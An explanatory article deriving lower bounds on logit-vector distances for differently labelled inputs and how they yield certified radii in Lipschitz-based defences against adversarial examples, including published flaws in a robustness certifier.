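# Lower bounds on the distance between logit vectors of differently labelled inputs in certified defences against adversarial examples

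## Logits, margins and certified robustness

A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that, for a given input, no change smaller than a stated size can alter its prediction. Researchers developed such defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a neural network err. One family of certified defences limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. This family relies heavily on a simple geometric fact. If a classifier correctly classifies two inputs with different labels, each by some margin, then their lists of class scores must lie at least a certain distance apart. That distance is easy to compute, and it constrains both the network and the data.

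### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Goodfellow and his colleagues took GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. They moved each value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), although a person sees no difference between the two.

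Random noise of the same size rarely does this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of change on images of handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. One of their small networks made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations that they chose by optimisation, with an average size of 0.058, made the same network misclassify every training image.

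Defences against adversarial examples are hard to evaluate. The obvious test is to attack the defended network and count how many inputs it still classifies correctly, but this test has often overestimated robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Their new attacks broke six completely and a seventh in part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more, even though the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defences.

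When an attack fails, one search procedure has found no adversarial example, but one may still exist. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. For the same reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats resistance to existing attacks as a bare minimum that does not show what a further attack might do.

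*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes measured robustness from certified robustness by what would refute each claim. If a network keeps 90% accuracy under attack, one more adversarial example doesn't contradict that figure, which already allows for failures. But a single counterexample inside the guaranteed region would disprove a certificate for a particular input, so only a mathematical argument can support one.

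### Certified radius and certified robust accuracy

The size of a change is measured here by the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + …), so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The distance between two images is the norm of the difference between their pixel values. Work on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, often uses a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that distance, an attacker could shift a single colour value by 36 levels on the 0–255 scale, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

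A certified radius for an input x is a distance r, computed from the model, within which the prediction at x provably cannot change. It is a lower bound, so the nearest input that changes the prediction may be much further away. A method that always returned r = 0 would be sound but useless.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the computational demands of several ways to obtain such a radius. Exact verification expresses the network as a system of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any counterexample exists, a problem that is NP-complete for common networks. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so its guarantee holds only with high probability and each prediction needs many runs of the network. The methods relevant here bound the network's sensitivity in advance, so a single run gives both the prediction and its radius.

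To score a whole model, researchers fix a radius ε and report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for a large model of this type. On CIFAR-10, the model classifies 92.7% of unaltered test images correctly, and its certified robust accuracy is 81.7% at ε = 36/255 and 55.8% at ε = 108/255. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the paper's best model for ε = 36/255 classifies 57.0% of images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 41.2%. A separate ImageNet model trained for ε = 1 classifies 41.0% correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 22.4% at that radius.

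Even a radius of 1 would not cover the perturbation in the panda example. If every value of a 224 × 224 colour image changes by one level out of 255, each change is invisible, but the 150,528 changes together have an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5.

Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a method may fail to certify an input that is safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for its models and notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified robust accuracy.

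A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with the same confidence, so all its predictions are certified. To account for such cases, certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, so this classifier would score 10% at every radius on a test set with ten equally common classes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues add that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, so a certificate does not show whether somebody tampered with the input.

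### Logits and margins

A classifier with K classes computes one raw score per class for an input x. The vector of these K scores, f(x), is the logit vector, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest score. For example, if there are three classes and f(x) = (2.0, 0.6, −0.4), the classifier predicts class 1.

Most networks then apply softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Here it gives roughly 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the prediction stays the same. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) leave out softmax and certify the logits directly.

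The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the correct label of x is 1, then m = 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. If it is 2, then m = 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and its size is the lead that a perturbation would have to eliminate to change the prediction. In deployment, the correct label of a new input is unknown, so one measures the lead of the highest-scoring class instead. That lead can certify that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

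A margin of 1.4 does not by itself guarantee any particular level of protection, and even a large margin gives little protection if the scores can change very fast. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The first, an ordinary ResNet-56, starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The second, which is designed to limit its sensitivity, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

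### How fast the scores can move

A Lipschitz constant puts a limit on that speed. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The map that sends (u, v) to (2u, 0.5v) doubles distances along the first axis and halves them along the second. No distance more than doubles, so L = 2 is a Lipschitz constant. Larger numbers such as 3 or 100 are also valid, but the smallest gives the tightest bound. For a classifier with L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the logit vector by at most 0.2. Dividing the margin by a multiple of L gives a certified radius.

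Finding the smallest Lipschitz constant L of a deep network is computationally hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute because the network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the second by at most L₂, two inputs at distance d are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. Repeating this step for every layer shows that the product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues used this argument in 2013. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector, the smallest constant is the norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1 and so leaves the product unchanged.

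The product is a valid bound, but it can be far too large. For example, if the map above is followed by one that sends (u, v) to (0.5u, 2v), each map has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the two maps together return every point to where it started, so the true constant is 1. The bound is reached only when each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer has just stretched, which need not happen in real networks.

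This slack compounds in deep networks. The norms that Szegedy and colleagues list for the eight main layers of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computes a more careful bound of about 2,500 for AlexNet's convolutional part, whereas the largest ratio of output change to input change in its samples was 0.0073. That gap somewhat exaggerates the looseness, since sampled pairs tend to miss the worst case, and the true constant lies between the two figures. Still, a certificate has to use the upper figure, and an L in the thousands leaves almost no certified radius. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't show that they exist.

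The usual remedy is to design the network so that the product stays small, most directly by using orthogonal layers. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that such a matrix preserves every distance: ‖W(x − y)‖₂² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖₂². For example, a quarter-turn of the plane sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Each orthogonal layer therefore has constant 1, and the product stays 1 for any number of layers if the activations between them also have constant 1. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. Shrinking the weights can also keep the constant at or below 1, but *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) notes that layers that merely respect this limit can weaken the gradients that training relies on, and that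 orthogonal layers avoid this problem.

### Two inputs with different labels

The input x used so far has label 1, logit vector f(x) = (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) and margin m = 1.4. A second input, x′, has label 2 and logit vector f(x′) = (0.3, 1.3, 0.1). Its margin, m′ = 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, is positive, so the classifier also classifies x′ correctly.

The two logit vectors cannot be equal, because class 1 leads in the first and class 2 leads in the second. They cannot be nearly equal either, because changing the first into the second means removing class 1's lead of 1.4 and then giving class 2 a lead of 1.0. The labels and margins alone therefore imply a minimum distance between the logit vectors. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, they also imply a minimum distance between x and x′.

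## Deriving the lower bound from two margin conditions

Suppose that x has label i and a margin of at least m, and that x′ has label j and a margin of at least m′. A margin is the lead over the highest-scoring other class, so the lead over any particular other class is at least as large. In particular,

f_i(x) − f_j(x) ≥ m and f_j(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ m′.

Write d = f(x) − f(x′) for the difference between the two logit vectors. Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms for each class gives

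d_i − d_j ≥ m + m′.

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then d_i − d_j is the inner product of d with e_i − e_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The vector e_i − e_j contains one 1 and one −1, so its length is √2, and

m + m′ ≤ d_i − d_j ≤ √2 · ‖d‖₂.

Dividing by √2 gives the pairwise bound:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≥ (m + m′)/√2.

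If both margins are at least m, the logit vectors are at least √2 · m apart. This holds for any number of classes and any kind of network, because the argument uses only the two logit vectors. A Lipschitz constant is needed only to turn this into a bound on the distance between the inputs.

In the running example, f(x) = (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) and f(x′) = (0.3, 1.3, 0.1). The margins are 1.4 and 1.0, so the pairwise bound is 2.4/√2 ≈ 1.70. The actual difference is d = (1.7, −0.7, −0.5), which has length √3.63 ≈ 1.91.

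All of the slack here comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Class 2 is the runner-up at x and class 1 is the runner-up at x′, so the first step loses nothing: d₁ − d₂ is exactly 2.4. To see what the second step loses, split d into two perpendicular parts:

(1.7, −0.7, −0.5) = 1.2 · (1, −1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The first part has length 1.70, which equals the bound. The second has length 0.87 and consists of a change of 0.5 in both class 1 and class 2 and a change of −0.5 in class 3, neither of which affects whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger logit. By Pythagoras, the two parts together have length √(1.70² + 0.87²) ≈ 1.91.

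### When the distance equals the bound

The distance equals the bound only if both steps lose nothing. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality here only when d is a multiple of e_i − e_j, and the condition d_i − d_j = m + m′ then determines the multiple:

d = ((m + m′)/2)(e_i − e_j).

The distance equals the lower bound when, going from x to x′, the score of class i falls by half of m + m′, the score of class j rises by the same amount, and all other scores stay the same. For example, if f(x) stays at (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) and f(x′) changes to (0.8, 1.8, −0.4), the margin of x′ is still 1.0 and the distance is now 1.2 · √2 ≈ 1.70. So the two margins alone cannot guarantee a larger distance.

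The even split explains the factor √2. If only the score of class 1 changed, it would have to fall by 2.4, so the logit vector would move by 2.4. Moving the two scores toward each other by 1.2 each changes their difference by the same amount but moves the vector only 1.70. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain the factor this way in their proof for a single input. They let the correct score change by a₁ and the highest other score by a₂, and note that |a₁| + |a₂| is at most √2 · √(a₁² + a₂²).

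Every pair of classes can attain the bound at once, however many classes there are. If every input with label k has the logit vector a · e_k, the correct class scores a and all others score 0. With three classes and a = 2, the vectors are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Each margin is 2, and each pair of vectors is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 apart, which equals the bound. Adding more classes in the same way doesn't change the margins or distances.

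With three or more classes, this arrangement requires equal margins. Suppose inputs with labels 1, 2 and 3 have margins m₁, m₂ and m₃, and all three pairs attain the bound. Going from the third logit vector to the first via the second must produce the same total change as going directly. For class 1's score, this means (m₁ + m₂)/2 = (m₁ + m₃)/2, so m₂ = m₃. The direct step leaves class 2's score unchanged, so its changes along the indirect route must cancel, which gives m₁ = m₃. If the margins are unequal, at least one pair must be further apart than its bound.

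### Weaker and stronger premises

If only x has a margin, and class j is known only to score at least as high as class i at x′, the same proof with m′ = 0 gives a lower bound of m/√2 on the distance. The literature on certified defences usually uses this one-sided form, because a certificate for x has to rule out every nearby input at which another class scores at least as high as class i.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove the one-sided form by minimisation. They discard every score except those of the two competing classes, which cannot increase the distance, and find the nearest point at which the two remaining scores are equal. At that point, both scores equal the average of their original values. For f(x) = (2.0, 0.6, −0.4), the nearest point is (1.3, 1.3, −0.4), at a distance of 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99.

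Applying the one-sided form twice also proves the pairwise bound. Class i leads at f(x) and class j leads at f(x′), so the line segment between the two vectors must contain a point where the two classes tie. The part before the tie is at least m/√2 long, and the part after it is at least m′/√2 long. In the example, these minimum lengths are 0.99 and 0.71, which add up to 1.70.

The pairwise argument is also slightly simpler, because the labels of the two inputs fix the two relevant classes from the start. A proof about the margin at a single input has to allow for the runner-up to change as the input moves. Tsuzuku and colleagues handle this with a separate lemma, which shows that the maximum of several scores cannot change by more than the largest change in any one score.

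If the classifier gets x′ wrong, the margin m′ is negative, but the bound still holds because the proof does not depend on the sign of m′. For example, if f(x′) = (1.5, 1.1, 0.2) and the label is 2, then m′ = −0.4. With m = 1.4 at x, the distance must be at least 1.0/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the actual distance is 0.93. When m + m′ is zero or less, the bound is trivial because a distance is never negative.

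The pairwise bound requires m′ to keep its negative value. If x′ has label 2 but the same logit vector as x, the margins are 1.4 and −1.4, and the bound is correctly 0. Replacing −1.4 with 0 would give a "minimum distance" of 0.99 between two identical vectors. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) defines the margin as zero whenever the classifier is wrong, but this is harmless for its purpose because a margin of zero never certifies anything.

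Without labels, i and j can be the predicted classes and m and m′ their leads. The bound then applies to any two inputs with different predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

The bound can also be loose when the runner-up is a third class. If f(x) is changed to (2.0, −0.4, 0.6), the margin is still 1.4, but it is now the gap between classes 1 and 3, while the gap between classes 1 and 2 is 2.4. With f(x′) = (0.3, 1.3, 0.1) as before, the margins still give a bound of 1.70, whereas the gaps between classes 1 and 2 give (2.4 + 1.0)/√2 ≈ 2.40. The true distance is 2.46. So if both full logit vectors are available, it is better to use the gaps between i and j than the margins, and each such gap can have its own Lipschitz constant.

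### Distance without a margin

The converse of the pairwise bound is false, because two logit vectors can be far apart even when one of the inputs is misclassified. Adding 10 to every score in (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) gives (12.0, 10.6, 9.6). This moves the logit vector by 10√3 ≈ 17.3 but does not change the order of the scores, the gaps between them or the softmax probabilities. If the first vector belongs to an input with label 1 and the second to an input with label 2, the classifier still gets the second input wrong by 1.4. With K classes, adding a constant c to every score moves the vector by |c|√K without changing any margin, so for a fixed nonzero c this distance grows with the number of classes.

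Subtracting the average score from each logit vector would remove this effect, but not others. For example, lowering the class 3 score from −0.4 to −20.4 moves the first vector by 20 but leaves the lead of class 1 over class 2 at 1.4. A training method that only pushed the logit vectors of different classes apart could therefore increase the distances between them without making any prediction more robust.

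A known distance between two logit vectors puts an upper limit on the sum of the margins, since the pairwise bound can be rearranged as m + m′ ≤ √2 · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂. If two differently labelled inputs have logit vectors 0.5 apart, their margins add up to at most 0.71, so at least one margin is below 0.36.

### From cross-entropy to a margin

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which for one input is −ln of the softmax probability of the correct class. A low enough loss guarantees a margin, and two such margins guarantee a logit distance. For an input x with label i, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of f_i(x) gives

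loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(f_k(x) − f_i(x))),

where the sum runs over all classes k other than i. Every term is positive, and the runner-up contributes e^(−m), so the loss is at least ln(1 + e^(−m)). If the loss is at most ℓ, then e^(−m) ≤ e^ℓ − 1, and therefore

m ≥ −ln(e^ℓ − 1).

The right-hand side is positive only when ℓ is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. When a classifier misclassifies an input, some other class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) uses this to prove that the loss of a misclassified input is at least ln 2. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) inverts the same function, ln(1 + e^(−q)), to define a smoothed version of the margin over a whole training set, and assumes that the training loss has already fallen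 below ln 2.

When the loss ℓ is 0.1, the margin is at least 2.25. Two differently labelled inputs that both have a loss of at most 0.1 must therefore have logit vectors at least 3.18 apart. The guaranteed distance falls to 0.61 at a loss of 0.5 and rises to 6.50 at a loss of 0.01.

The conversion is exact for two classes. With more classes it usually underestimates the margin, because it must cover the worst case, in which the runner-up has nearly all of the remaining probability. If nine wrong classes share that probability equally instead, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a margin of 4.45. In the running example, the losses of x and x′ are about 0.29 and 0.51, which imply margins of at least 1.09 and 0.40, and hence a distance of at least 1.05. The true margins gave a bound of 1.70.

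The loss also has to be that of the individual input, because an average loss of 0.1 over a dataset is compatible with some inputs having losses far above ln 2. With that average, at most 0.1/0.693 of the inputs, or about 14%, can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so at least 85% have a positive margin. If the losses of all inputs add up to less than ln 2, every input has a positive margin, because cross-entropy loss is never negative.

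*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) mentions a simpler inequality between loss and margin as one option for training: the margin is at least minus the cross-entropy. This bound is valid and differentiable, so an optimiser can use it, but it is never positive. A loss of 0.1 would only show that the margin is at least −0.1, which does not rule out two differently labelled inputs with that loss having identical logit vectors. The logarithmic formula is therefore the better choice for guaranteeing a distance.

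### Other norms

The same proof works for other ways of measuring the distance between logit vectors. For p ≥ 1, the p-norm of a vector v is (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + …)^(1/p). For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute entries, for p = 2 it is the ordinary length, and for p = ∞ it is by definition the largest absolute entry. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

d_i − d_j ≤ ‖e_i − e_j‖_q · ‖d‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

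The q-norm of e_i − e_j is 2^(1/q), which equals 2^(1 − 1/p). Hence

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖_p ≥ 2^(1/p − 1) · (m + m′).

| Norm | Pairwise bound | Bound in the running example | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | m + m′ | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| p = 2 | (m + m′)/√2 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| p = ∞ | (m + m′)/2 | 1.20 | 1.70 |

The difference vector that gave equality for p = 2 also gives equality for every other p, and it is the only one that does so except when p = 1 or p = ∞. With p = 1, the change can be divided between the two classes' scores in any proportion, or be entirely in one of them. With p = ∞, the other classes' scores can also change by up to (m + m′)/2 without increasing the distance.

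Luo and colleagues prove the one-sided p-norm result with Hölder's inequality, and Brau and colleagues build their basic certificate on it. Li and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant by 2^((p−1)/p), and Zhang and colleagues get the same guarantee by multiplying the margin by 2^(1/p)/2. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) instead bounds the change in the margin by twice the p-norm of the change in the logits. The factor 2 is valid for every p, but it is the best possible only for p = ∞. With Euclidean distances, it would reduce the bound in the running example from 1.70 to 1.20.

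Zhang and colleagues also use a two-sided inequality, for p = 1 and two classes, to help prove that a common type of network cannot achieve large margins on some very simple tasks, such as the logical AND of n binary values. The dataset for this task consists of the vector of n ones, labelled 1, and the n vectors with a single zero, labelled 0. The networks alternate weight matrices with activation functions that act on one value at a time, and each layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm.

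Pairing the all-ones vector with each of the n others gives n pairs. Zhang and colleagues show that, for such a network, the changes in any one score over these pairs add up to at most 1. A two-class network has two scores, so the total is at most 2, and for at least one pair the logit vectors are at most 2/n apart in the 1-norm. The two margins of that pair then add up to at most 2/n, so one of them is at most 1/n. Larger margins are possible on the same data, since a nearest-neighbour classifier that is also 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm has a margin of 1 on every input.

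### Classifiers with a single output

A two-class classifier can compare a single number h with a threshold τ instead of computing two scores. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) uses the bound in this scalar form. It studies medical-image encoders, which are networks with fixed weights that turn an image into a list of features. A small classifier, or head, uses these features to decide whether, for instance, a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The head separates a positive image from a negative one with margin m if h is at least τ + m for the positive and at most τ − m for the negative. Subtracting one condition from the other shows that the two values of h differ by at least 2m.

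The scalar bound has no √2 because the distance between two numbers is the absolute value of their difference. In a network with two logits, if h = f₁ − f₂ and the threshold is 0, the margins of h are the ordinary logit margins. The lower bound of m + m′ on the difference in h is then the inequality d_i − d_j ≥ m + m′ from the proof above, before Cauchy–Schwarz is applied. When both margins equal m, this bound is 2m, and Cauchy–Schwarz turns it into a lower bound of √2 · m on the distance between the logit vectors.

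The two forms agree as long as each is used with its own Lipschitz constant. If the logit vector has constant L, the difference f₁ − f₂ may have a constant as large as √2 · L. Dividing the scalar 2m by L would therefore overstate the guaranteed distance between the inputs by a factor of √2.

For Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the inputs to the head are the encoder's features, and the features of differently labelled images must be at least 2m/L apart. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) has the same inequality with m = 1. The *CANDOR* paper uses the inequality as a limit on the head. Its feature vectors all have length 1, so the inner product of two vectors measures their similarity. If the features of a positive image have a similarity of 0.95 to those of some negative image, m/L for that pair is at most 0.16, however the head is trained. A head could still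 classify both images correctly, because some function separates any two distinct feature vectors, but a larger margin would require its output to change faster.

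## From logit distance to a certified radius

The certificate for a single input is the one-sided case of the pairwise bound, with m′ = 0. Suppose x has label i and a positive margin m, and that adding a perturbation δ changes the prediction. Some other class then scores at least as high as class i at x + δ, so the logit vectors of x and x + δ are at least m/√2 apart. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, they are also at most L · ‖δ‖₂ apart. Together,

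m/√2 ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

Any perturbation that changes the prediction is therefore at least m/(√2 · L) long, and

r = m/(√2 · L)

is a certified radius for x. In the running example with L = 1, the radius is 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99 for x and 1.0/√2 ≈ 0.71 for x′. With L = 2, both radii would be half as large.

A perturbation of length exactly r can at worst produce a tie, and the prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties. One published certifier mishandled ties in a way that an attacker could exploit. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying only radii strictly smaller than r.

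### The edge of the class region

The quantity m/√2 is also the distance from f(x) to the nearest decision boundary in the K-dimensional space of logit vectors, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to prove the certificate. The points at which class i has the highest score form a region with flat walls, one for each other class. On the wall between classes i and j, the two scores are equal. The vector e_i − e_j is perpendicular to that wall and has length √2, so the distance from f(x) to the wall is (f_i(x) − f_j(x))/√2. The runner-up's wall is the nearest, at a distance of m/√2. In the example, f(x) is 0.99 from the wall with class 2 and 1.70 from the wall with class 3.

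The perturbed inputs within distance ε of x form a ball. The network may map this ball to a complicated shape, but every point of the shape lies within L · ε of f(x). If L · ε is smaller than m/√2, the whole shape lies inside the region of class i, so the prediction cannot change.

Fazlyab and colleagues write the condition as an upper limit on L, which must be at most m/(√2 · ε) to certify x at radius ε. For ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.98 for x and 1.41 for x′. Their paper is mainly about computing smaller valid values of L by convex optimisation. Under this condition, proving a value half as large doubles every certified radius without changing the network.

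In logit space, m/√2 is the exact distance to the decision boundary, but r may not be close to the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction. That depends on how much the network actually stretches distances near x.

Tsuzuku and colleagues reach the same radius without mentioning regions. Their Proposition 1 follows the margin as the input moves. The margin can shrink by at most √2 times the distance that the logit vector moves, so at x + δ, still measured for label i, it is at least

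m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

which reaches zero at ‖δ‖₂ = r. This proof also gives the margin that must remain inside the radius. With L = 1, every input within 0.5 of x still has a margin of at least 1.4 − 0.71 = 0.69.

For other norms, Brau and colleagues give the radius as m/(2^(1 − 1/p) · L), measuring both inputs and outputs in the p-norm. But the proof requires the p-norm only for the logit vectors. The perturbation can be measured in any norm, as long as the p-norm of the change in the logits is at most L times the size of the perturbation in that norm. Randomised smoothing uses different norms for the perturbation and the logits.

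### Why only the ratio of margin to L counts

Multiplying all the logits of a network by 10 changes none of its predictions. In the example, f(x) becomes (20, 6, −4) and the margin rises from 1.4 to 14, but L also rises from 1 to 10, so the radius is still 0.99. The softmax probability of class 1 rises from 0.75 to more than 0.999999, and the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.29 to less than one millionth. The scaled network therefore looks far safer if judged by margin, confidence or loss.

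A small Lipschitz constant also does not guarantee a large radius by itself. Dividing the original logits by 100 reduces L to 0.01, but it also reduces the margin to 0.014, so the radius is still 0.99. The margin is therefore informative only when L is known, and vice versa. Many certified networks have L = 1 by design, so their certified radius is m/√2.

Rescaling the inputs, by contrast, changes the radius, because the radius is a distance between inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, distances between inputs are 255 times as large, L is 255 times smaller, and the radius of 0.99 becomes 252, though it still covers the same images. Comparing published radii only makes sense if they use the same pixel scale.

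Scale can also move from one layer to another. Halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights changes neither the function the network computes, because halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, nor the product of the layers' norms. This rescaling is harmless in exact arithmetic, but it was enough to defeat a real certifier.

### When the computed L is too small

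The certificate is valid only if L is a true upper bound. If L is too small, the computed radius will be too large, and the error can't be detected from the output.

Most programs compute L as the product of the layers' spectral norms. The standard method for finding the spectral norm of a weight matrix W is power iteration. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and uses ‖Wv‖₂/‖v‖₂ as the estimate. Each step turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. But the spectral norm is the maximum stretch over all vectors, and the estimate is the stretch of only one, so it approaches the norm from below, while a certificate needs an upper bound.

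The map from (u, v) to (2u, 0.5v) has norm 2. If the iteration starts from (1, 1), its successive estimates of the norm are 1.46, 1.996 and 1.99999. If it starts from (0, 1), every estimate is 0.5, because the starting vector has no component in the u direction, which the map stretches most. A certifier that used 0.5 would return radii four times too large. A random starting vector almost never has a u component of exactly zero, but if that component is close to zero, the iteration needs more steps.

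Tsuzuku and colleagues correct for this by adding an error term computed from the last two iterations. With one random start, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that the corrected value is at least the true norm. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure to less than 10⁻¹².

Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of the original, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. For the same map, the bounds are 2.06 with no iterations, 2.002 with one and 2.000004 with two. Stopping early makes the certified radius somewhat smaller but never produces a false certificate.

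### Flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the certifier code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with their method for training globally robust networks. They found three exploitable flaws in addition to the code's reliance on power iteration.

The most damaging was a bug in the step that rescales the vector during power iteration. It made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a network, with no robustness training, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 98.45% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which left the true constant essentially unchanged.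 The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, meaning it certified all but three of the correctly classified images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Anyone could publish such a network and advertise it as robust, and a buyer who checked with this certifier would confirm the claim. Further robustness training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because an attacker who chooses the initial weights can still cause false certificates after that training.

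Another bug made the code certify every output in which all scores were equal, at any radius, although the margin and the correct radius are both zero there. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three image datasets they tried. The remaining flaw came from rounding. For networks with very small weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies an unlimited radius.

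Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the programs written in it. They assumed a few standard facts about matrices and norms, and proved that whenever the program certifies an output, the prediction is constant within the stated radius. The program uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing too long, it cuts them to 16 decimal places after each iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error.

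The new certifier's extra rigour reduced certified accuracy very little on networks that nobody had tampered with. Its figures were within 0.01 percentage points of the old certifier's on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, so the old certifier's results for these networks were probably about right. The drawback was computing time, which reached hours for the CIFAR-10 network, a small one that classified only 57.7% of the test images correctly.

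### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof and the derivation of r both assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, usually with 32 bits or fewer, and round after almost every operation. Strictly speaking, a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

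Certificates are not always conservative enough to absorb such tiny errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples for each of the three networks from the Dafny study. In 32-bit arithmetic, the counterexamples had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search through images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates.

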